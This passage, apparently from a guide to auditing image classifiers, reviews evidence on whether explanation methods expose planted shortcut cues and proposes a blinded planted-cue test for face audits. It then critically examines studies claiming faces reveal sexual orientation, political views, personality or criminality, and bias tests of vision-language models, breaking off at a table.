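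- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two kinds of model on a picture with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the cue as well.

All three use an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the tag and the second is for the blur. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture.

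| Task and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, K-SSD | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Bone age, CCM | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| Bone age, FAM | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| Knee, K-SSD | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
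| Knee, CCM | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Knee, FAM | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| Dogs, K-SSD | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Dogs, CCM | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Dogs, FAM | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

When the picture contained the tag, the heat maps usually marked it reasonably well. They did poorly on the blur, with no known-signal value above 0.35. They also marked the tag in models that ignored it, so an auditor who saw a bright tag could not have told whether the model relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal tag map of 0.76 in normal models and 0.71 in models that relied on the tag.

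Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps don't reveal an unknown cue, but the cause-for-concern values are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods they were only 0.22 to 0.42, so the two models' maps differed considerably even without the cue. That could be a warning sign or just the ordinary difference between two networks trained from different random starting values. Comparing normal models with one another would help settle this, but the tables don't include that comparison.

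Two other kinds of explanation also depended on the auditor knowing the cue. Concept vectors revealed a model's reliance on the tag and the stripe, but not on the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between normal models and models that relied on a planted cue. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on an answer. It revealed the cue only if the auditor started with a picture that contained it and noticed that the top-ranked training pictures did too.

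ACE, an automatic version of concept testing, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants learned in advance which kinds of misleading cue might be present. All participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

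| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the cues and saw concept vectors tended to reject the faulty model. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept vectors gave the faulty model a median of 3, significantly lower than people who saw no explanation did, while still giving the normal model a 4. They seem to have noticed something, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

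All of this concerns X-rays and dogs, so applying it to face classifiers is an inference. Unsuspected cues could well be harder to find in faces. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray looks out of place once a heat map highlights it, but lipstick may not, because it is on a part of the face that people expect a gender classifier to use.

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained networks to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, varying how strongly gender predicted the job. They counted a Grad-CAM map as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gendered headwear. When all the doctors in the training pictures were men and all the nurses were women, or the reverse, 38 of 200 maps met this standard, compared with 32 of 200 for the network trained on balanced pictures. The difference in accuracy between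 groups was 19.4 or 25.9 points for the skewed networks and 2.0 for the balanced one. An auditor who saw only the maps would have had little reason to prefer the balanced network.

Heat maps also become less informative when a cue is only partly reliable. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on half of the cat pictures. The network mistook many cats without a watermark for dogs, but few of the heat maps for those pictures highlighted where the watermark would have been. Another network relied on the animal's colour, but its maps highlighted the face and body, so it appeared to be working properly.

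### Evidence that the information is there

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged the conclusion that explanations fail to reveal unknown cues. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether the network relied on the cue. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing gives 50%.

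| Pictures and planted cue | Heat maps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

For the 3D shapes, the reader did almost as well with heat maps of pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated categories. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used. Explanations can therefore contain information that people don't notice.

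They also showed why the earlier similarity values need a baseline. In a simple test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the other two. The reader's accuracy on them was 51%, which correctly showed that the maps contained no information.

The two studies are compatible because they ask different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether someone would notice a cue without knowing what it was. In the other study, the reader had already seen explanations from 140 networks, with labels showing which ones relied on the cue it had to detect. An auditor usually has one classifier and no such examples. That study also used simple computer-generated shapes, where a small change in a heat map stands out more than it would on a portrait. A harder test would train the reader on one cue and test it on networks that rely on another.

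### Newer tests with planted cues

More recent studies still plant cues, but they differ in how much the person or program looking for the cue knows about it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of some training pictures of dogs, varying the share of dog pictures with the square across 17 levels from 0% to 100%. The researchers then added the square to pictures of ships and measured how much of the explanation fell inside it. This shows how detection depends on the shortcut's strength, but it corresponds to the known-signal measure because the researchers knew where to look.

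*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) presents CFKD, a method that doesn't require anyone to know the cue in advance. CFKD generates edited pictures that show what would change the classifier's answer, and uses feedback from a teacher to correct the classifier. The paper reports better results than alternative methods on five datasets. It measures success by how well the corrected classifier performs, so a good result doesn't mean that anyone could have named the cue beforehand.

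The most encouraging result comes from audio classifiers. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, selected recordings so that a misleading correlation was either present or absent. Their program collects the moments that explanations mark as important and groups those that recur, so that people can listen to them. It reliably uncovered learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. The participants in the dog study had to judge the explanations on their own, whereas this program finds patterns across many explanations. A burst of laughter is also easy to recognise in isolation, which isn't true of a slight difference in lighting between portraits.

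### A planted-cue check for a face audit

An auditor who finds no unexpected cue needs to know how likely the search was to find one. The experiments above suggest a way to measure this, although none of them tested the whole procedure on face classifiers:

1. Choose a model that resembles the audited classifier as closely as possible in task, type of network and training photographs. A loose match weakens the result, for the same reason that findings about a stand-in model may not apply to the product.
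2. Choose several cues that differ in visibility, such as a small mark in the corner, a slight tint on the lips and a faint background blur. Add each to the training photographs of one category, in different proportions.
3. Train several copies with each cue and several without, using different random seeds. Use the score of Adebayo and colleagues to confirm which copies rely on the cue. Include copies with intermediate scores, because a real classifier may rely on a shortcut only partly.
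4. Have a colleague shuffle the models and keep the key. The analyst uses the same tools, the same kind of photographs and the same amount of time as in the real audit, without knowing which cues exist or how many models have one.
5. The analyst writes down every suspected cue before the colleague reveals the key.

The detection rate is the share of models with a planted cue for which the analyst named that cue. The false alarm rate is harder to define, because a model without a planted cue may still have learned a real shortcut from its photographs. If the analyst says that such a model relies on lipstick, for example, the analyst may be right. The colleague should therefore edit the suspected cue in a set of photographs and count a false alarm only if the edit changes the model's output no more than an irrelevant edit does.

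A second analyst should repeat the search after learning which cues are possible. If only the second analyst succeeds, the tools can only confirm cues that someone already suspects. A third analyst should see the models' answers but no explanations, to test whether the explanations help.

Suppose the first analyst names the cue in 14 of 20 models that have one and reports a cue in 3 of 20 that don't. The detection rate is 70% (95% Wilson interval 48% to 85%), and the false alarm rate is 15% (5% to 36%). The auditor should report the rates separately for each kind of cue, since a rate averaged over a visible mark and a faint blur wouldn't be accurate for either. With only a few models per cue, the intervals will be even wider.

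These rates also help to interpret the result for the audited classifier. Suppose that one in five classifiers of this type relies on a hidden cue like the planted ones. If the analyst reports a cue, the probability that it is real is

0.2 × 0.70 / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 54%.

If the analyst reports nothing, the probability that the classifier relies on an unsuspected cue falls from 20% to about 8%. The initial 20% is a guess that the auditor has to justify. The calculation also applies only to cues about as visible as the planted ones, so finding a planted mark in the corner of an image is little evidence that the analyst would find a trace of compression.

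## A worked case: predicting sexual orientation and political views from faces

In 2017, a study caused a media uproar by reporting that software could tell gay people from straight people by their faces more accurately than human judges could. Wang and Kosinski published it the following year as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. Given photos of a gay man and a straight man from a dating site, their classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and the figure for women was 71%. Most of the later dispute has been about whether the classifier was responding to the shape of people's faces or to the way they groom, pose and photograph themselves.

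### What the labels recorded

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 pictures of white people from public profiles on a US dating site. They labeled each picture with the orientation that the user had declared there. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang argue that people looking for a partner have little reason to lie about their orientation.

The labels may therefore be mostly right, but they cover only people who are open about their orientation, at least on a dating site. Such a classifier could do the most harm to people who hide their orientation, who may groom and photograph themselves differently. The study also left out bisexual people, so it doesn't show how the classifier would sort them.

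### Pairwise accuracy when one group is rare

The 81% is an AUC, which means that when the classifier compares a randomly chosen gay man with a randomly chosen straight man, it scores the gay man higher 81% of the time. It doesn't measure how accurately the classifier would pick out gay men in a crowd, where they are a small minority and the faces don't come in such pairs.

Suppose the classifier scores 1,000 men, of whom 50 (5%) are gay. The AUC alone does not determine the number of errors, so assume also that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The averages of the two groups are then

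d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.81) = 1.24

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 73% of each group correctly. The table compares it with a stricter threshold that flags only the 50 highest scores.

| Threshold | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Share of flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 37 of 50 | 254 of 950 | 13% |
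| 50 highest scores | 15 of 50 | 35 of 950 | 30% |

At the halfway threshold, seven of every eight men flagged as gay are straight. The stricter threshold lowers that share but misses 35 of the 50 gay men. Labeling every man straight would be correct for 95% of them, which is more accurate than the classifier at either threshold.

Kosinski and Wang accept this arithmetic but consider it the wrong test, since a rule that labels everyone straight identifies no gay men. In their example, the classifier is given five photographs of each of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, and has an AUC of 91%. The 100 men with the highest scores include 47 gay men, compared with 7 in a random 100. Someone hunting for gay men would find that useful, so a low share of correct flags does not make the classifier harmless. The incorrect flags would also put many straight men under suspicion.

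### From face shape to hormones

Wang and Kosinski did not train a network from scratch. They used VGGFace, an existing face recognition network, and fitted a simple statistical model to its embeddings. A second classifier used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw. Their argument about the cause runs roughly as follows:

1. VGGFace's developers trained it to recognise the same person in different photographs, so its embedding should mainly describe fixed features.
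2. The outline of the face predicts orientation by itself, with an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women, and people cannot easily change their outline.
3. The faces are atypical for their gender. Gay men tend to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians tend to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women.
4. According to the prenatal hormone theory, same-sex attraction arises when male fetuses get too little of the hormones called androgens or female fetuses get too much. Androgens also shape the face.
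5. The theory therefore predicts the pattern in step 3, and finding the pattern supports the theory.

They also suggested hormonal explanations for two other differences, the fainter beards of gay men and the darker skin of straight men.

The last step is the weakest. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, points out that this test had little chance of refuting the theory. If the faces had not differed, the theory's supporters could have said that the hormones mainly affect behaviour. Many other processes could produce a difference in face shape, including genes, diet and how other people treat someone who looks a certain way.

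Step 3 also has a problem, because the published composites and outlines exaggerate the differences between typical gay and straight people. The composites combine the 100 faces that the classifier rated most or least likely to be gay, and the outlines combine 500. Calling Bullshit suggests a control in which researchers split the photographs into two random groups, train a classifier to tell them apart, and make composites of the faces it sorts most confidently. If those composites also look different from each other, the original ones are poor evidence.

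Human judges reached 61% accuracy for men and 54% for women, but they had no practice, whereas the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples. The comparison therefore does not show that the classifier detected something invisible to people. Calling Bullshit argues that people may notice a baseball cap, glasses and sideburns but be bad at working out what the combination implies.

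### Glasses, makeup and camera angle

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered an explanation that does not depend on differences in face shape. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on AI at Google, and Todorov was a Princeton psychologist who studied first impressions. They noticed eyeshadow on the composite straight woman but not on the composite lesbian, and glasses on the composite gay man. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation.

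The answers matched the composites. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay people of both sexes were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely to have a beard or moustache than men attracted to men, and 29% more likely to work outdoors, which would darken their skin. The difference in facial hair disappeared among men in their forties, which fashion explains much more easily than prenatal hormones do.

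A single answer was enough for a crude classifier. For a pair of women, one straight and one lesbian, the rule is to guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and to toss a coin if both or neither do. If p_s and p_l are the shares of straight women and lesbians who wear it, the rule is right with probability

½ + ½(p_s − p_l).

It was right 63% of the time, which requires a difference of only 26 percentage points between the groups. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%, close to the 71% achieved by Wang and Kosinski's classifier. Height, a physical trait that does differ between the groups, gave an accuracy of only 51%.

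This shows that differences in presentation are large enough to produce such a result for women, but not that the classifier used them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave no such figure for men, for whom predictions from photographs had been more accurate.

Makeup and glasses cannot explain the results of the classifier that used only the positions of points on the face, but camera angle might. Photographing a face from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, the same differences Wang and Kosinski had interpreted as masculine. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera low, straight women hold it high, and gay people hold it closer to eye level. A low camera also makes the nostrils more prominent, and the nostrils in the composite images fit this pattern.

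In *Who Are We Now?*, Agüera y Arcas later cited a study of the dating app Tinder in which men were more than twice as likely as women to take photos from below. That study covered only heterosexual people, so the claim about gay people still depended on the composites.

Step 1 of the argument also looks doubtful. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a test in which the researcher Tom White trained classifiers on VGGFace's output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and another picked out every face turned to the right among 576 test images. Training a network to recognise people in varied photographs evidently does not remove expression and pose from its embeddings. Probes of other recognition networks could also detect glasses and lipstick.

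### Kosinski and Wang's reply

Kosinski and Wang answer that their study is about privacy and "is not about sexual orientation or its origins". Widely available software can predict orientation from facial images, and for someone living under a hostile government it makes little difference whether the software relies on their jaw or their hairstyle. People make many grooming choices without thinking, so they could not easily hide the signs. This is a sound defence of the warning about privacy, and the evidence about eyeshadow does not weaken it.

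They do not give up face shape, however. They point to several checks:

- The classifier was about as accurate on Facebook pictures as on the dating site's. But people choose their Facebook pictures too, so the same habits could be at work in both.
- Human judges did no better on these pictures than judges in earlier studies had done on standardised laboratory photographs. This suggests that the pictures were not unusually revealing to people, but the classifier may weigh the same cues better.
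- Heat maps were bright on the face and dark on the background. A heat map cannot distinguish a large jaw from a jaw photographed from below.
- The differences agree with the prenatal hormone theory, which the note treats as support for the classifier. The original paper had said that its results gave "strong support" to the theory. Each is then evidence for the other, and neither has independent support.

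### A replication with blurred faces

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating-site photographs from many countries. Leuner rebuilt both original classifiers and added a third, which used only a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares for each face. The table gives the accuracy for one photograph per person.

| What the classifier used | Men | Women |
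|---|---|---|
| Face recognition embedding | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of points on the face | 62% | 72% |
| 25 blurred squares | 63% | 72% |

The 25 squares show no usable outline of a nose or jaw, yet they predicted orientation as well as the positions of the facial points did, so a result of this size does not require detailed face shape. The squares still show brightness and colour, which could come from skin, makeup, lighting or the camera. When Leuner reduced each face to a single colour, accuracy was barely better than chance.

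Leuner's percentages may not be directly comparable with the originals. The thesis describes calculating them from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, which usually gives a lower figure.

The replication also differed from the original on which parts of the face were informative. Wang and Kosinski had found the outline at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's data, the eyes were among the best predictors, the outline was among the worst for women, and men's noses had no predictive value. If hormones gave gay people distinctive jaws, we would expect the jaw to be informative in both datasets.

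A more basic problem is where the photographs came from. The first dating site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. All the straight users came from the first site, but about 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from the other two. A classifier could do well by recognising the website. Leuner mentions that sites may compress pictures differently, and the ImageNet experiment with compression settings shows that networks can learn such traces. Blurring would erase most of the fine traces but not differences in brightness or colour processing. Leuner also did not match the groups by age, race or country. Training and testing only on photographs from the first site would remove the differences between sites.

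Leuner then tested some of the critics' suggestions:

- **Beards.** With equal shares of bearded men in both groups, accuracy was still 67%. Before balancing, 57% of the straight men and 44% of the gay men had facial hair. By the same formula as for eyeshadow, that difference alone would give an accuracy of only 56.5%. Beards are therefore not the main cue, but they could be one of many.
- **Glasses.** Balancing them also left men's accuracy at 67%. But 20% of both gay and straight men in this collection wore glasses, so there was no difference to remove. Among women the shares were 20% and 4%, and too few straight women wore glasses for Leuner to run the test.
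- **Head angle.** The thesis concludes that it is not correlated with orientation, but its own figures show weak correlations, up to 0.10 for vertical angle in women and 0.16 for sideways tilt in men. With bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.16 would by itself give a pairwise accuracy of about 59%. Leuner had also discarded photographs with steep angles, which would hide part of any effect.
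- **Deliberate changes.** Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two portraits, changing the camera angle and their glasses, facial hair or makeup. All three classifiers gave the same answer for both portraits of each person. But six photographs are very few, and Leuner compared only the answers, not the more informative scores.

### What the background gives away

In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) looked for differences between gay and straight people's dating-site photographs and then altered the pictures. On average, gay people wore glasses more often than straight people, and gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

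Dawei Wang masked more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained, and the border still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. Blurring each picture down to three numbers, the brightness of its red, green and blue, also left some information about orientation.

The border result shows that the face is not the only part of such pictures that carries information about orientation. The result from three brightness values shows that a classifier can predict orientation without face shape, though skin could still contribute to those values. Neither result shows how much of the original classifier's accuracy came from these cues. Masking and blurring also failed to protect people from such predictions, which supports Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy but not their account of the cause.

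### Political views in a million profile pictures

Kosinski (2021) next applied the method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, using pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Given pictures of a liberal and a conservative, the classifier told them apart 72% of the time among US dating-site users and 73% among US Facebook users. When both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, the figures were 68% and 71%.

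Users reported their own political views, but the study left out many of them. On the dating site, 27% called themselves conservative or very conservative and 23% liberal or very liberal. The sample excluded centrists, people who did not know their orientation, and those who chose labels such as "Libertarian". It included Facebook users only if they answered three questions consistently. The accuracy therefore applies to people with a clear political identity, and classifying everyone else would probably be harder.

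Photos of liberals and conservatives came from the same sites, which avoids one weakness of Leuner's collection. A classifier trained on US dating-site pictures also reached 71% on Facebook, so its cues cannot be specific to one website.

To find out what those cues were, Kosinski measured several nameable features and tested how well they predicted the Facebook users' political views.

| Information used | Pairwise accuracy |
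|---|---|
| Facial hair or glasses, each alone | 51–52% |
| Emotional expression | 57% |
| Head orientation | 58% |
| All of these together | 59% |
| A 100-question personality test | 66% |
| Face recognition embedding | 73% |

Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look more surprised and less disgusted. But all the named features together predict political views much less accurately than the embedding does, so most of what the classifier used is still unidentified.

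Subtracting one accuracy from another does not show how much each cue contributes, so the remaining 14 points can't be attributed to face shape. On the bell-curve assumption, an accuracy of 73% means the groups are 0.87 standard deviations apart, and 59% means 0.32. If the named and unnamed cues were independent, the unnamed ones alone would give a separation of √(0.87² − 0.32²) = 0.81, or an accuracy of about 72%, so the named features may account for very little.

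The unnamed cues could still be something other than anatomy. The list omits makeup, lighting, picture quality and camera distance. Software estimated expression and head pose, and its estimates correlated with human ratings at only 0.72 on average, so the 59% may understate what these features contribute. Kosinski concedes that a broader set of better measurements could account for the whole result.

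### Shirt collars in Danish campaign photographs

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, looked for the cues in about 3,300 portraits of candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections. They labelled each candidate left or right according to party. Party is easy to verify but only a rough guide to a person's views. Politicians also choose their portraits to win votes. The researchers converted the portraits to greyscale because red and blue are party colours in Denmark.

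The average heat map for women was bright on the face, and the one for men was also bright on the shirt collar, which the usual cropping had left in. The researchers cropped the men's pictures again and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. The test set was 15% of the sample, which is fewer than 500 men, so four points amounts to at most 20 of them. The drop is plausible but could partly be chance.

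Accuracy for women was also 61%. These figures are the percentage of single faces classified correctly, so they are not directly comparable with Kosinski's pairwise figures. On Danish members of parliament, the same networks classified 61% of women and 57% of men correctly.

Rasmussen and colleagues then correlated the networks' predictions with named features. The networks were more likely to call smiling candidates right-wing, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.11 for women and no clear correlation for men, and a measure of masculine face shape was unrelated to the predictions for men. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the predictions, so here too the named features leave nearly all of it unexplained.

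### Photographs taken in a laboratory

Removing most of the suspected cues before taking the picture gives a stronger test. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, photographed 591 people at a US university. The participants put on black T-shirts, removed jewellery, makeup and any facial hair, and pulled back their hair. They sat upright, faced a camera at eye level and relaxed their faces. Each person received a score from conservative to liberal based on five questions about voting and political attitudes, which is a better label than a party or a one-word label on a profile.

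The classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with these scores after the researchers had removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. That accounts for about 5% of the variation. If both quantities were normally distributed, the classifier would pick the more liberal of two random people with probability

½ + arcsin(0.22)/π = 57%.

This is the best evidence that something other than deliberate presentation links faces to politics, at least weakly. The effect is smaller than in the profile pictures, where the equivalent correlation was 0.38. But the laboratory classifier was also trained on far fewer faces, so the difference does not measure how much presentation contributed.

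The researchers then took a classifier trained on the white participants and tested it on pictures of 3,401 politicians from three countries. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with the politicians' party, so the link is unlikely to be an accident of one student sample.

The abstract reports that human raters had almost the same accuracy as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but this is the highest of 15 unstable values, each based on a different number of ratings per face. A single rating per face gave 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation reached 0.21 with 11 ratings averaged for each of 145 faces, and fell to 0.02 with 13 ratings for each of 59 faces. Reporting the highest value makes people look better at the task than they probably are.

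Among the white participants, conservatives tended to have larger lower faces relative to the distance between their eyes. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The heat map, made by covering small squares of the image, was brightest around the eyes, eyebrows, nose bridge and mouth. Hair and background hardly mattered.

Some cues could have survived the preparation. Face wipes do not remove a suntan or restore plucked eyebrows, and sorting people only into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" leaves differences in ancestry within each group. Even if facial anatomy is linked to political views, the cause of the link would still be unclear. Kosinski and colleagues describe three possibilities: people may develop the character that others see in their faces, genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics, or a way of life may change the face. None of the three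 studies of sexual orientation used photographs like these, so the result does not settle the dispute over sexual orientation.

### Personality and criminality

Researchers have since extended such predictions to the labour market. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used an existing algorithm to estimate five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, from the LinkedIn profile pictures of 96,000 business school graduates. They report that the scores predict school rank, pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does.

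This does not establish that the scores measure personality. If employers pay more to people who look conscientious, a score that captures only looks will predict pay. Agüera y Arcas describes experiments in which how trustworthy a face looked influenced people's judgments of a chief executive's conduct and their choice of investment partners. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* reports that the researchers considered biological links as well as how people present themselves in photographs. The algorithm is also contested. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, it comes from a 2020 paper, one of about two dozen cited as "ML-laundered".

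An auditor could ask some of the graduates to take a personality test and compare the results with the scores given to their pictures. The auditor could also score several pictures of each person to see whether the score depends partly on the picture used.

*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) has a more modest aim. Its system, GlanceFace, predicts apparent personality, the impression a face makes on other people, so onlookers' ratings are the right label. Its developers state that this is not the person's intrinsic personality and that nobody should use the predictions for high-stakes decisions.

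Labels are least reliable in attempts to detect criminals. Agüera y Arcas examines a 2016 paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who reported nearly 90% accuracy in telling "criminals" from "non-criminals". The 730 criminals were men whom Chinese authorities had convicted or were seeking to arrest, while the pictures of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the internet. In the six published examples, only the non-criminals wear white collars, and the criminals look less friendly. The classifier may have relied on clothing, expression or the source of the picture.

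Photographing everyone under the same conditions would remove those cues but would not fix the label, which records whom the police sought and the courts convicted. Agüera y Arcas cites a study of convicted murderers in which those with untrustworthy-looking faces were more likely to have been sentenced to death. If faces sway verdicts as well as sentences, a classifier trained on convictions could reproduce the prejudices of judges and juries as if they were signs of guilt.

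## Auditing models that judge faces and explain themselves in words

The classifiers for sexual orientation and political views each gave one kind of answer. A vision-language model takes a photograph and a written question and replies in words, so whoever writes the question decides what the model classifies. Users can submit the same portrait and ask whether the person is honest, what salary would be suitable or whether a security check is needed. An auditor therefore tests a combination of model, question and answer format, and the result may not hold for another combination.

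The answers can also vary when nothing has changed. Many models choose their words partly at random, and the order of the options can affect the choice. If the model returns no score, the auditor can estimate one by asking repeatedly:

φ(x) = (number of favourable answers about picture x) / (number of valid answers).

The effect of an edit is the change in this score, as with other classifiers. But a vision-language model may also refuse to answer, and the auditor can ask for its reasons.

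### Fifty versions of each face

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type. They made about 50 edited versions of each, with changes such as glasses, a beard or different clothes, which gave about 25,000 images. To save computing time, they left out edits that were subtle, redundant or implausible, and evaluated 15,726 images.

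Six fairly small open models chose one description of each person from each of 25 pairs, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The researchers used four arrangements of the options and three random seeds, so each φ is based on up to 12 answers.

The models scored groups differently even before any edits, and gave elderly and obese faces less favourable descriptions. For each pair of descriptions, the researchers computed the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, then averaged the results. These averages were 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. The standard deviation of two values is half the difference between them, so women's and men's scores typically differed by about 6 percentage points.

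About 15 attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift caused by the edits. Clothing style had the largest effect, followed by facial hair, makeup and glasses. If all 34 attributes in the evaluation had equal effects, 15 of them would account for 44%, so the influence is concentrated, but less than it seems from the 80% alone. The figure also depends on which attributes were tested, and adding the subtle edits that the team left out would probably make the influence look more concentrated.

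Averaged over the six models, the edits made almost no difference in about 68% of comparisons and produced a change of at least 0.25 in 18%. The median effect was 0.167 (two answers in twelve) for worn or distressed clothing and 0.121 for formal clothing.

The effect also depended on the trait being judged. On average, the edits raised the score for "stylish" by 0.244 and for "wealthy" by 0.114, but hardly changed those for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". The total therefore includes some effects that are hardly prejudice, such as judging someone in a smart outfit to be stylish. Some edits had opposite effects on the two genders. Multiple piercings, for instance, lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011.

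Clothing may rank first partly because the clothing images show the whole body, whereas the original faces and all other edits show only the head and shoulders. Seven of the eight styles that the paper breaks down by age raised the scores of young faces, and some of that rise could come from the wider view. Comparing two full-body pictures avoids this problem and shows that clothing clearly matters. For young faces, smart casual clothes raised the score by 0.082 and streetwear lowered it by 0.067.

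Kolli and colleagues also report that smart casual clothes helped elderly faces about twice as much as young ones (0.173 compared with 0.082). But elderly faces started with lower scores, so they had more room to rise. This could also explain why obese faces gained more from formal clothes, and lost less from worn ones, than thin faces did.

### Forced choices about people who don't exist

These tests measure only how much a model's answers depend on appearance. They can't measure how often the model is wrong, because an invented person is neither honest nor dishonest.

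Kolli and colleagues tried to discourage refusals by telling the models that there was no correct or preferred answer and that they should reply with only "(a)" or "(b)". They excluded any refusals that still occurred. The results therefore show which description a model picks when it has to pick one, but not whether it would make such a judgment unprompted, or whether clothing would still matter if the model also had a person's work history.

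A forced choice can also turn a slight leaning into a consistent preference. If a model has almost no basis for choosing between "loyal" and "disloyal", a small change in the picture may reverse its answers.

The team reviewed 90% of the images and found 98% of those acceptable, but reviewers may have missed some unintended changes, as in other tests with edited faces. The results also don't show how much these attributes matter in ordinary photographs, where clothes, lighting and expression vary together.

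### One set of faces, three tasks

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. An image editor produced ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders, for 480 images in total. The study tested five models on three tasks, but reports pairwise results for only four of the models and salary recommendations for only three.

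| Task | What the model received | Main results |
|---|---|---|
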